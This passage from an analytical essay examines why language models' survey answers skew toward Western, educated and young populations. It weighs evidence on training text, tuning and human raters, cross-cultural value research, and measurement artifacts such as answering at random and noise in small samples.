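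The number of users did not correlate with closeness, so they dropped it. The number would have mattered if every user in the world contributed equally to what a model learns. They tested the other two by mediation analysis. For internet freedom, for example, this method multiplies the effect of wealth on internet freedom by the effect of internet freedom on closeness at a given level of wealth. The product estimates how much of wealth's effect passes through internet freedom.

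For the share of people online, the products were between −0.02 and −0.10, and none was significant. For internet freedom, they were between −0.15 and −0.22, and all were significant. Internet freedom could so account for roughly a third of the effect of being Western and a quarter of the effect of wealth, leaving most of both effects in place.

The weak result for the share of people online counts against the simplest demographic account, in which a model resembles internet users everywhere and countries differ mainly in how many they have. Much of the correlation that Atari and colleagues found between internet use and similarity to GPT may come from wealth, which tends to accompany internet use. The test is less informative about more refined accounts, because the share of people online doesn't show which of them write, and two countries with equal shares may have very different authors.

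Internet freedom is hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues chose it because censorship keeps people's real opinions out of online text. Kazemi and colleagues make a similar point about Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, where online text may not reflect what people would tell an interviewer in private. But countries with a free internet also tend to have tolerant populations, who may resemble the model for reasons unrelated to censorship. Mediation analysis can't rule this out, since it assumes that nothing else links internet freedom to a population's closeness to the model.

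The censorship account also has difficulty explaining the results for East Asia. Qi and colleagues sorted the countries into four groups by how well the model matched them on each question. The model matched two of the groups about equally well, and clearly better than the other two. One contained the English-speaking countries and parts of western Europe and Latin America. The other contained Russia and the major East Asian countries, which were on average rich, educated and industrialised but did not have especially free internets.

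The grouping used only answers to prompts that named a country, so it shows that GPT-3.5 could imitate a Japanese or Korean respondent fairly well, perhaps because a lot has been written about Japan and Korea. It doesn't show that the model gives East Asian answers when the prompt names no country. This makes it weaker evidence than it seems for a skew toward rich and educated societies rather than Western ones. Naming countries improved the match only slightly overall, and wealth still strongly predicted how close the match was.

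The coefficients also describe a model several generations behind those now in use. Qi and colleagues chose it to make the method workable, because GPT-4 and other newer models tended to put almost all their probability on one option and refused more questions.

### Online text in each language

If the amount of text explains the skew, a model should be most accurate about the values of people whose language is most common online. Kazemi and colleagues tested this on 21 country-language pairs, using 94 WVS questions for each pair and 29,590 human respondents in total. They favoured languages spoken mainly in one country, such as Amharic and Burmese, and asked each question in the local language. They told the model to answer as a citizen of the country and averaged its answers over three runs. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the human average by at least 50% of that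 average.

A language's share of websites, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 72% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for the later GPT-4o. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most. Hindi and Swahili did not fit the pattern, and Kazemi and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the wide use of English in India and Kenya.

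Kazemi and colleagues' way of counting errors may exaggerate the contrast. On a scale from 1 to 10, it allows an error of one point when the national average is 2, and four points when the average is 8. The WVS asks whether acts such as divorce are justifiable on a scale where 1 means never, so a two-point miss would count as an error for a conservative country but not for a liberal one. Ethical questions were among the three topics on which languages with little text had markedly higher error rates. The researchers also left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate for a language with so many websites. Including it would probably have weakened the relationship.

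Their study measured how accurately a model imitates a named population, not whom it resembles by default. A model could imitate Ethiopians badly because its training data included little Amharic, while its default answers still reflected the views of educated people everywhere. The languages with the least text also belong mostly to poor countries, so the study can't separate the effect of scarce text from that of other conditions that accompany poverty. Languages with little text gained about 10 percentage points on the others when OpenAI moved from GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o, and the link between accuracy and website numbers weakened. The supply of text on the web alone doesn't determine a model's performance, because developers can add other data and train differently.

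### Who rates the answers

Tuning involves a second, much smaller group of people. Developers first train the base model on examples of good responses, then usually on comparisons in which a rater has chosen the better of two answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports a survey answered by 19 of the raters for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About nine in ten had a university degree, and nearly three-quarters were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans.

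The two explanations make different predictions about these raters, who were young and educated but mostly not Western. The GPT-3.5 models that grew out of this work still had a Western skew, so the raters' nationalities evidently didn't make the models answer entirely like people in Manila or Dhaka. Perhaps educated young people in those cities would already give answers much like the models', as the demographic explanation predicts. But the raters also followed instructions from an American company, which may have left little room for their own values. It is difficult to learn more from later models because most collections of human ratings since InstructGPT have come without any description of the raters, as Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) observe in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*.

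Ryan and colleagues compared two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters, with four chat models that developers had tuned from them. They took their questions from GlobalOpinionsQA, a collection drawn from international surveys, and kept the 245 that people in all seven of their chosen countries had answered. They measured agreement as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers are identical and grows as they differ. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this divergence ignores the order of the answer options.

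For Llama 2 and its chat version, the lead of the United States over three other countries was as follows, in percentage points of agreement:

| Country compared with the United States | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model agreed slightly more with Nigerians than with Americans, and the chat model agreed more with Americans. Ryan and colleagues found this reversal in every model they tested. The position of Germany, Australia and Brazil relative to the United States did not change significantly.

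Llama 2's results before tuning are a serious problem for the view that training text alone explains the skew. The base model had learned only from text, most of it in English, so if the text had produced the whole skew, the skew should have been there before tuning. Instead, the base model leaned only slightly toward the United States over China, hardly at all over Jordan, and toward Nigeria over the United States.

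Tuning may instead have uncovered a skew that was already present. A base model tends to continue a questionnaire rather than answer it, and may spread its probability almost at random over the options. Such answers can match a divided country's by accident. Tuning teaches the model to answer the question, and the views it then gives may be ones it picked up from the training text. Comparing agreement scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and the 2.5-point lead for Nigeria is small enough for formatting to affect it.

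Human raters cannot be the direct cause of the skew in most of these models, because only Llama 2 Chat learned from human ratings. For the other three, the developers had GPT-4 judge the answers. OpenAI had already tuned GPT-4, so it may have passed on preferences from OpenAI's raters, but only indirectly.

The first stage of tuning, in which the model copies example responses, may matter more than the ratings. The example set for one model was 99.9% English. In a separate test, Ryan and colleagues had models guess the secret word in recorded word games between English speakers. After the first stage, one Mistral model's accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. The later training on ratings made much less difference. The test measured comprehension, so it shows that training on example responses can improve a model's understanding of Americans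 more than of other speakers, but not that it changes the model's values.

Tuning a model on ratings also does not always change its opinions. Starling, one of the chat models, was tuned using a reward model, a
separate program that scores answers in place of a human judge. Ryan and colleagues had this program score answers naming each of 181 countries to questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with how favourably Americans had rated them in a 2017 Gallup poll. Starling's own preferences did not follow that ranking and stayed close to those of the other models built on Mistral. Tuning apparently left the views from the original training text in place on subjects it did not cover.

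Tuning did not make Brazil fall behind the United States the way China did, although Brazil and China have similar incomes and average schooling. If tuning had moved the models toward young and educated people in general, both countries should have fallen behind to a similar degree. Brazil is culturally closer to the West than China is, which suggests that tuning made the models more Western as well as more like graduates. But this comparison covers only two countries and uses small models from 2023.

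*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), by Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, tests whether a model's values come from its training text or its tuning. They reasoned that the text should make a question in Danish bring out Danish values, whereas tuning that is mostly in English should pull the answers toward American ones. They asked three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models to imagine surveying random people on a topic, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, and never named a country. Another model sorted the imagined answers into for and against. The researchers then correlated the share in favour of each topic with the share in the WVS and its European counterpart.

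In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones. In Danish three were, and in Portuguese none. Differences in who writes the training text can't easily explain the Dutch result, because the Netherlands is as rich, educated and connected as the United States. If models simply resembled people with those advantages, they should match the Dutch at least as well as the Americans. The Portuguese result is just as hard to explain if American tuning shifts models toward American values in every language, unless the large amount of Portuguese text, much of it from Brazil, was enough to offset that shift.

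Models that were more skilled in a language did not reliably match its speakers' views more closely. Among the Gemma models, greater skill went with a closer match in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched worse. Rystrøm and colleagues found that consistency, meaning how far a model gave the same views when they reworded a question, was a better predictor. The models were less consistent than random samples of real respondents, and even the best match with a human population was a correlation of about 0.4. With answers this unstable, a difference between two countries on a single model could easily be noise, so the Dutch pattern deserves attention mainly because it appeared in five of the six models.

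## Whether educated, young and online people share values across countries

The demographic explanation works only if educated, young and online people hold similar values in every country and differ from others in their own country. Psychologists and management researchers debated both points long before anyone surveyed a language model, and all their evidence comes from people.

### Values that most people share

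Much of the argument uses a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Values, in his sense, are broad goals that guide people in many different situations. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, distinguished ten types and assessed the theory with evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. The ten form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other:

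| Category | Values | Opposite category |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | Self-transcendence |

The European Social Survey (ESS), which regularly asks Europeans about their attitudes, measures these values with 21 short descriptions of people. Respondents say on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. Because some respondents give high ratings to everything, Schwartz recommends subtracting each respondent's average rating from each of their answers. A positive score then means that a value matters more to that respondent than their other values do on average.

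People in most countries rank basic values in a similar order. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. Respondents rated benevolence, self-direction and universalism as most important, and power, tradition and stimulation as least important. The same pattern appeared among schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. In 83% of the samples, the average ratings correlated at 0.80 or more with the common pattern.

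The pattern appeared in samples of the general population as well as among teachers and students, so it is not specific to educated people and does not support the demographic explanation. A ranking that nearly everyone shares cannot make a model resemble graduates more than other people, or Americans more than Egyptians. The correlations also leave room for disagreement, since two countries can both put kindness near the top and power near the bottom while one cares much more about tradition.

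### What a small share of variance means

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how far people in the same country share values. They used a Schwartz questionnaire answered by 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, the ESS descriptions answered by 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and the WVS answered by 84,887 people in 62 countries. The ESS and WVS samples were representative.

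The usual measure for this purpose is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in answers that lies between countries:

intraclass correlation = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

The share of variation in values that lies between countries is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if all the people in each country answer alike but the countries differ. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong. Only conformity values showed a pattern that made them good candidates for measuring a culture's shared outlook. They ruled out response style, such as a habit of choosing extreme answers, as an explanation for these results. They also ruled out the reference-group effect, in which people judge themselves against their neighbours,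 so that a fairly conformist person in a very conformist country reports being independent.

Nationality can make more difference to people's values than a degree does, even when the intraclass correlation (the share of variance that lies between countries) is low. Suppose that this share is 0.10 and that people within each country have a standard deviation of 1. The between-country variance is then 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the country averages have a standard deviation of 0.33. If those averages follow a bell curve, two countries picked at random would differ by 0.38 on average. A difference of 0.3 between graduates and non-graduates in the same country would be smaller than that.

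| Country's share of variance | Standard deviation of country averages | Typical gap between two countries | Expected gap between the two extremes of 60 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.74 | 3.0 |

The last column matters for Western skew because the best-known comparisons involve countries near the extremes. Even with a share of 4%, the two most distant countries would differ three times as much as graduates and non-graduates do in this example.

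The within-country share also includes much besides the effects of education, age and internet use, such as personality, upbringing and careless answers. If half the population has a degree, a gap of 0.3 between graduates and everyone else accounts for only about 2% of the total variance. The fair comparison is therefore between 10% for country and 2% for education, not the full 90% within countries. The gap would have to be about 0.67 for education to match a country share of 10%.

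Nationality is still not a good guide to an individual's values. With a gap of 0.38 between two countries, a random person from the higher-scoring country would score above a random person from the other only about 60% of the time. Many Egyptians would be closer to a model than many Americans are. Under the demographic explanation, education, age and internet use would also identify which Egyptians those are.

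### Whether occupation and class divide people better than nationality

The strongest claim for similarity across borders comes from management research. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) suggests that a Manhattan lawyer's work-related values may be more like a Shanghai lawyer's than like those of a construction worker a few blocks away. This is nearly the same comparison as the one between the Cairo graduate and the rural American.

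One meta-analysis combined 558 studies that used the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which has four dimensions: individualism, acceptance of unequal power (power distance), emphasis on competition and success over care and relationships (masculinity), and discomfort with unpredictable situations (uncertainty avoidance). When the data were divided among 32 countries and regions, country accounted for 16% to 21% of the variance on these dimensions.

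Occupation, divided into seven categories, explained about half of the variance in power distance and more of the variance in individualism than country did. Education explained somewhat less than country on power distance and uncertainty avoidance, although it had far fewer categories. Age and gender explained little. Decade of birth explained more than age, but Taras and colleagues calculated it by subtracting a sample's average age from the year of the survey. Power distance and uncertainty avoidance have been falling worldwide, so the variance that birth decade explains partly reflects when a study took place.

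Some of their ranking depends on the statistic they chose. For masculinity, country explained 18.5% of the variance and occupation 12.8%, yet they judged occupation the more meaningful grouping because its F-statistic was 18.3, against 6.2 for country. The F-statistic adjusts for the number of groups, which is reasonable because 32 groups will explain more variance than seven by chance alone. But it measures explanatory power per group, so it favours groupings with fewer categories. If the percentages are ordinary shares of explained variance, correcting them for chance would still leave country about three percentage points ahead of occupation.

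Several of the alternatives that outperformed country, including economic freedom, long-term unemployment and corruption, were themselves features of countries. Grouping people by their country's economic freedom cannot normally separate them better than grouping them by country. It could do so here only because economic freedom changes over time, the researchers merged some countries into regions, or the comparisons used different samples. The results for these country-level measures don't show that similar individuals share values across borders.

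The data were also sample averages, not individual answers. "Within-country" variance here means differences between, for example, a study of Chinese students and a study of Chinese managers, including any differences in how the researchers ran them. Country can explain much less of the variance in individual answers. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's data in which it explained 1% to 7%, and Hofstede himself reported 4.2%.

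The average respondent in the 558 studies was 28.9 years old and had 14.1 years of education. Although most of the samples were therefore fairly young and well educated, country still explained a sixth to a fifth of the variance among them. This counts against the idea that young, educated people hold the same values everywhere.

A second analysis grouped the samples into clusters with similar values. For individualism, four clusters fitted best, and they followed wealth, with higher individualism among people of higher social class and people in richer countries. Country itself was not a significant predictor. The result partly supports the demographic explanation, because social class predicted individualism in addition to national wealth. But it also suggests that a lawyer in a poor country would be less individualistic than a lawyer in a rich one. None of the variables recorded whether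 individuals used the internet.

### The same types of people in different proportions

In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013) sorted 61,299 ESS respondents from 33 countries into types by their answers to the 21 descriptions, without using national averages or any information about where respondents lived. Six types fitted the data best, and every country had members of all six.

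The proportion of people in each type varied widely between countries. Two types, which put concern for others far above personal success and were comparatively open to change, made up 45% of people in the Nordic countries and 41% in Western Europe, but only 16% in Mediterranean countries and 12% in post-communist ones. Their combined share correlated at 0.85 with national income per person. One of the two included 36% of the French and 4% of Russians.

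Magun and colleagues defined the types by values, so a French and a Russian member of the same type have similar values by construction. The result looks like a composition effect, with the same kinds of people everywhere in different numbers, but it supports the demographic explanation only if membership depends more on education, age or internet use than on country. Magun and colleagues expected country and age to matter most, because earlier research had found that these had the strongest effects on Schwartz's values.

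Values were more evenly divided among the six types in Nordic and Western European countries than elsewhere. Magun and colleagues suggest that social development begins with a few people who adopt the values of more advanced countries. If these people in poorer countries are mostly young graduates who write online, their text could resemble Western text while most of their compatriots think differently. The survey shows that such a minority exists but doesn't show that it is young, educated or online.

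### The case for nations

Other researchers think that focusing on variation among individuals misses what a culture is. In *Nationology* (2021), Christian Welzel, a political scientist and a vice-president of the association that runs the WVS, summarises an article he wrote with Plamen Akaliyski, Michael Bond and Michael Minkov. The article compares a nation to a centre of gravity that keeps subcultures within the orbit of the national culture, though other influences pull on people too.

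Their evidence comes from the World Values Survey. Individuals' values clustered in concentric circles around their nation's average. When the researchers averaged people's answers by town or region, nation accounted for most of the remaining variation. Groups within five large countries clustered by nation. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups and a range of socio-demographic categories explained very little beyond what nation did.

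Nation's share of the variance is high after averaging partly because averaging cancels out most individual differences. If country accounts for 10% of the variance among individuals, it accounts for about 85% of the variance among the averages of randomly chosen groups of 50 compatriots. Welzel and his co-authors regard this as removing random noise to reveal a national tendency. That is a fair defence of national averages, which studies of language models also use. But a town contains both graduates and non-graduates, so averaging by town also hides most of the effect of education.

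The finding about socio-demographic categories is harder to reconcile with the demographic explanation. If education divided people strongly within each country, adding it to nation should have improved the prediction. However, a meaningful difference between countries or education groups can look negligible when expressed as a share of variance. An education gap of 0.3 standard deviations would add only about two percentage points, although it is nearly as large as the typical gap between two countries when country's share is 10%. Counting nation first also credits it with any effect that comes from countries having different numbers of graduates.

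Comparisons of regions have a similar limitation. *Clustering of 316 European Regions on Measures of Values* (2013) recounts Minkov and Hofstede's finding that regions in Africa, Asia, Latin America and English-speaking countries tended to cluster by country on WVS questions. Magun and colleagues object that such work compares only regional averages and ignores differences between people within each region.

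Ronald Inglehart and Welzel made a bolder claim in 2010, writing, as quoted by Magun and colleagues, that differences between countries "dwarf the differences within given societies". On their cultural map, an ellipse showing the average standard deviation within countries took up only a tiny part of the chart. For this to be true, country would have to explain much more of the variance than Taras and colleagues found. Magun and Rudnev's earlier research on Europe found the opposite for Schwartz's values. The national averages were much closer together than twice the standard deviation within countries, so the populations overlapped heavily. Europe has a narrower range of countries than the world map, which may explain part of the disagreement.

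The two camps are partly answering different questions, and Western skew raises both. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, separate a tradition that studies how culture shapes individual minds from one that compares whole societies, and argue that confusion between their aims is slowing the field's progress.

### Broad values and opinions on divorce, homosexuality and religion

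The choice of questions may explain more of the disagreement. Schwartz's descriptions concern broad goals such as independence, security and helping others. Inglehart and Welzel's map relies heavily on opinions about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride. Nearly everyone can approve of kindness, but laws and religious teaching differ sharply on same-sex relationships and divorce. A graduate in Cairo and one in Chicago might rate kindness and independence equally highly and still disagree about whether homosexuality is justifiable.

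A summary of an earlier wave of the WVS, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Key Political Data*, reports that the map's two dimensions explain more than 70% of the variation between countries. In societies at the traditional end of one dimension, religion is very important, people defer to authority and most reject divorce. The 70% refers only to variation among national averages. It shows that countries differ in a consistent way on these subjects, but country could still explain only a small part of the variation among individuals.

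Studies of language models mostly use the WVS, so agreement on Schwartz's values may exaggerate how similarly graduates in different countries would answer the questions put to models. Similarly, country explained less of most models' alignment with individuals on Schwartz's descriptions than on the broader set of questions that Wightman and colleagues used. However, Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries even though the WVS was one of their three sources.

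### Whether a degree has the same effect everywhere

Graduates could differ from their compatriots in every country, but in different directions. Wightman and colleagues describe two studies that seem to conflict on this point. Miles and Yeh (2022) found that the effects of demographic traits on personal values vary significantly between countries. Vilar, Liu and Gouveia (2020) found that culture made little or no difference to how age and gender relate to values.

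The second study covers only age and gender, so it doesn't show that education has the same effect everywhere. It suggests that young people may differ from old people in a similar way in many countries. Miles and Yeh's result is a serious problem for the demographic explanation if a degree makes people less traditional in some countries and more traditional in others, but a minor one if only the size of the effect varies.

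The psychologist Patricia Greenfield argued in 2014, according to Wightman and colleagues, that values vary so much within countries because people adapt them to local social and demographic conditions. On this view, a Cairo graduate and a Chicago graduate should share values to the extent that their circumstances are alike. Both have spent years in school and live in a large city, but they may differ in income, in how much they depend on relatives and in the laws they live under. The theory therefore supports a demographic baseline only where education, age and internet use capture the circumstances that shape values.

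### Whether the questions measure the same thing

All these comparisons assume measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying values give the same answers wherever they live. Researchers usually test a scale made up of several questions in three steps:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every country.
- Metric invariance means that each question is equally closely related to the underlying value in every country.
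- Scalar invariance means that people with the same underlying value also give the same average answer to each question.

Suppose one translation uses a harsher word for "obedience", so everyone in that country rates it a point lower. The question may still distinguish obedient people from independent ones within the country, but the national average will be too low. The scale would then have metric invariance without scalar invariance. Researchers could compare the effect of education in that country with its effect elsewhere, but they couldn't safely compare the national averages.

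Wightman and colleagues report that Alemán and Woods (2016) found the WVS value scales failed the first two steps, configural and metric invariance, outside advanced post-industrial democracies. This undermines comparisons between the West and other countries most of all, because the scales don't work the same way in both groups. Part of the distance between Egypt and the United States on a cultural map could come from the scale itself. The finding also weakens some evidence for the demographic explanation, because without metric invariance, researchers can't be sure that graduates in both countries differ from their compatriots on the same value.

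Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) and Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011) found stronger evidence that the ESS descriptions are valid across countries, including metric invariance. That makes them suitable for comparing how education or age relates to values in different European countries, but it doesn't guarantee that national averages are comparable. The evidence also doesn't extend to the rest of the world. Strack and Dobewall quote Bilsky and colleagues' conclusion that, even within the ESS, Schwartz's circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies".

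Many studies of language models compare answers one question at a time instead of combining them into a scale. Differences in translation and in what words mean in different places can still affect the results, and these differences are harder to detect because tests for invariance need several questions about the same value. Comparing graduates and non-graduates who answered the same questionnaire in the same language avoids differences in translation, although people with little schooling may still understand some questions differently.

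## Education and age gaps in whose answers models match

In 2023 and 2024 researchers tested whether models answer more like educated and young people than like others in the same country, as the demographic explanation requires. They compared each group's answers with a model's default answers, the ones it gives when the prompt doesn't tell it whom to imitate. They found gaps in the expected direction for some models, but the gaps were small, and several may come from how the researchers measured them. The models are also several generations old.

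### Education and income in the United States

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by Pew Research, an American polling organisation. The questions cover subjects such as guns, privacy and trust in science, and the set includes the answers of thousands of Americans. The researchers sorted these people into 60 groups by education, age, income, religion, politics and other traits. They then put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter of each option.

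Their representativeness measure averages an alignment score, based on the Wasserstein distance, over the questions. Each model has one score with the American public and a separate score with each group. The table compares davinci, the base version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model tuned on human feedback.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
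| High school graduates | 0.790 | 0.690 |
| College graduates | 0.780 | 0.710 |
| Postgraduates | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base model's answers matched those of the least educated Americans best and those of postgraduates worst, and the tuned model did the opposite. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that tuning on human feedback had shifted models toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. They noted that these groups resemble the raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT, though they could not tell who had rated answers for the models they tested.

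Their full results are more mixed. Only two of the five tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, matched postgraduates clearly better than people who had not finished high school. A third, text-davinci-001, matched every level of education about equally well, and the other two still matched the least educated best. The two that matched postgraduates better were also built on a base model other than davinci, so tuning may not explain the whole change. AI21's models allow a cleaner comparison, because one of them is the tuned version of another. Tuning lowered the score with the least educated from 0.827 to 0.812 and barely changed the score with postgraduates, from 0.788 to 0.789, so the tuned model still matched the least educated better, but by a smaller margin.

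The tuned model, text-davinci-003, matches every group less well than davinci does. It did not move closer to graduates: its score with postgraduates is 0.716, compared with 0.775 for davinci, though the drop was smaller than for other groups. The main reason for the lower scores seems to be that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people in any group disagree with each other. If 60% of a group approve of a policy, a model that always approves scores 0.6 with them and a model that is evenly split scores 0.9, even though the first model gives the majority's answer.

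Santurkar and colleagues checked for this by replacing the answers of each political group with the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were then close to those of liberals and moderates, and it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. They describe the result as almost a caricature of those groups. They did not report the same check for education levels. They also looked at one trait at a time, and American graduates are on average more liberal than other Americans, so the education gap may be partly political.

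Even in text-davinci-003, the gap between the most and least educated is only 0.032, about half the gap between liberals and the very conservative. A gap this small would produce only a small difference between countries with different education levels. Because text-davinci-003 usually gave a single answer, a country's score would be roughly the weighted average of its groups' scores. If one country had 40 percentage points more postgraduates than another, and correspondingly fewer people who had not finished high school, its score would be only about 0.013 higher (0.4 × 0.032). The gap between the United States and Egypt for DeepSeek-R1 is 0.11. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and surveys, but education would have to matter far more outside the United States, or on WVS questions, to explain a gap of that size.

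### Models that answer almost at random

The base model's apparent likeness to poorer and less educated Americans may be an artifact of how it answers multiple-choice questions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly government survey on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. The models tended to pick whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers presented the options in many different orders and averaged the results, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question.

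A model that answers yes-or-no questions at random will best match the groups that are most evenly divided. If it answers yes half the time, it scores 0.9 with a group in which 60% say yes and 0.65 with a group in which 85% do. It would get the same scores if 60% and 85% were the shares saying no, so these scores are not evidence of the model's opinions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew polls too. Among the income groups, the poorest Americans gave the most evenly spread answers, which would explain why base models seemed to match them. People over 65 and widowed people, two of the groups Santurkar and colleagues singled out as poorly represented, gave the least evenly spread answers in their categories. The pattern also held for about 60 national populations on questions from the WVS and Pew's global surveys. This is another reason to distrust small national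 differences like those Ryan and colleagues found in base models.

It is less clear whether this explains why some tuned models matched graduates better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift could be an artefact of the models' preference for certain letters and positions. Santurkar and colleagues had shuffled the options and still found much the same groups closest to each model, but they tried only one new order for each question. Random answering also fits text-davinci-003 poorly as an explanation, unless the model's confident choices changed with the order of the options. Three tuned Llama models, the ones trained with the most computing power, did not follow the pattern before the researchers corrected for order.

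The census questions are a harsh test because they cover personal facts, such as sex and health insurance, that don't apply to a model. Spreading probability evenly across the answers is therefore reasonable. Opinion poll results are more relevant to Western skew.

### Education and region among online volunteers

A study of people from many countries could in principle separate education from nationality. For *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through LabintheWild, a website where people take short tests to learn how they compare with others. They gave 16,299 ratings in two tasks of 300 items each. In one, they judged how socially acceptable an action was, such as telling a woman what to do. In the other, they judged whether a statement was hate speech.

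Santy and colleagues averaged each volunteer group's ratings of every item and correlated these averages with the answers of several systems, including GPT-4. GPT-4's answers on social acceptability correlated at 0.69 with the ratings of college-educated volunteers and at 0.59 with those of volunteers who had not reached high school. The correlation was 0.74 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.47 for people from Latin America. The researchers concluded that the systems and datasets they tested align mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people.

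But the groups differed greatly in size. Volunteers from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per item, while Latin Americans gave fewer than one. Averaging 28 people's ratings largely cancels out individual quirks, so the result is a good measure of what the group thinks. A single person's rating still contains those quirks, which make it a less reliable measure of the group's view and lower its correlation with anything else.

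The size of this effect follows from a standard formula in psychology. If ρ is the reliability of a single person's rating, the reliability of an average of k people's ratings is

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and the correlation that researchers observe is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of R. Suppose that ρ is 0.4, which is close to the level of agreement that Santy and colleagues report within many of their groups, and that GPT-4's true correlation with every group is 0.75. With 28 ratings per item, R is 0.95 and the observed correlation should be 0.73. With one rating per item, R is 0.4 and the observed correlation should be only 0.47.

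| Volunteers | Ratings per item | Correlation with GPT-4 | Expected if the true correlation is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | 15 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Professional school | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Pre-high school | 1.4 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| English-speaking countries | 28 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| "Confucian" countries of East Asia | 1.8 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Latin America | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Baltic countries | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

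The last column assumes one rating per item for Latin America and the Baltic countries, because items with no ratings drop out of the correlation. Its values are slightly too low for small groups, because some of the remaining items had two or three ratings.

Noise alone could therefore produce the whole difference between English speakers and Latin Americans. It would also produce a larger gap between the college-educated and pre-high-school groups than Santy and colleagues found. Neither gap is good evidence that GPT-4 was more aligned with one group than the other, although it may have been.

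The Baltic result shows that a small group doesn't always get a low correlation. However, volunteers in this task rated about 18 items each on average, so the 140 Baltic ratings may have come from only about eight people. When Santy and colleagues grouped volunteers by where they lived at the time, instead of where they had lived longest, the Baltic correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.33, on just 53 ratings. The East Asian result is somewhat better supported, with 528 ratings. GPT-4 matched these volunteers as well as it matched English speakers, despite the extra noise. That fits the demographic explanation, because people who visit an academic website to rate sentences from an English-language collection are probably better educated than most people in their countries.

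GPT-4's ratings correlated least with those of people who had been to professional school, so agreement did not rise steadily with schooling. The youngest age band was 10 to 20, and its members gave almost a third of the ratings. Some of the pre-high-school volunteers may therefore have been children still at school rather than adults who had left early. On hate speech, the correlations were almost the same for the college-educated (0.39) and the pre-high-school group (0.38).

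Santy and colleagues also did not break down their results by country and education together. More than 70% of the social acceptability ratings came from people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, so the figure for college-educated volunteers mostly describes people from those countries. It does not measure how well GPT-4 matched graduates in Latin America. Everyone in the study was online, so it could not test the effect of internet use.

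*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) comes closer to comparing both factors, using public surveys from Chile and the United States. Models predicted Americans' answers more accurately than Chileans', even after the researchers accounted for socio-demographic traits, which is evidence for a national effect. Education, gender and religion had more influence on accuracy in Chile, while race and political identity mattered more in the United States. This suggests that findings about education in one country may not apply in another. But the prompts described each respondent's traits, so the study measured how well models imitate people, not whom they resemble by default.

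### Age, and the schooling that comes with it

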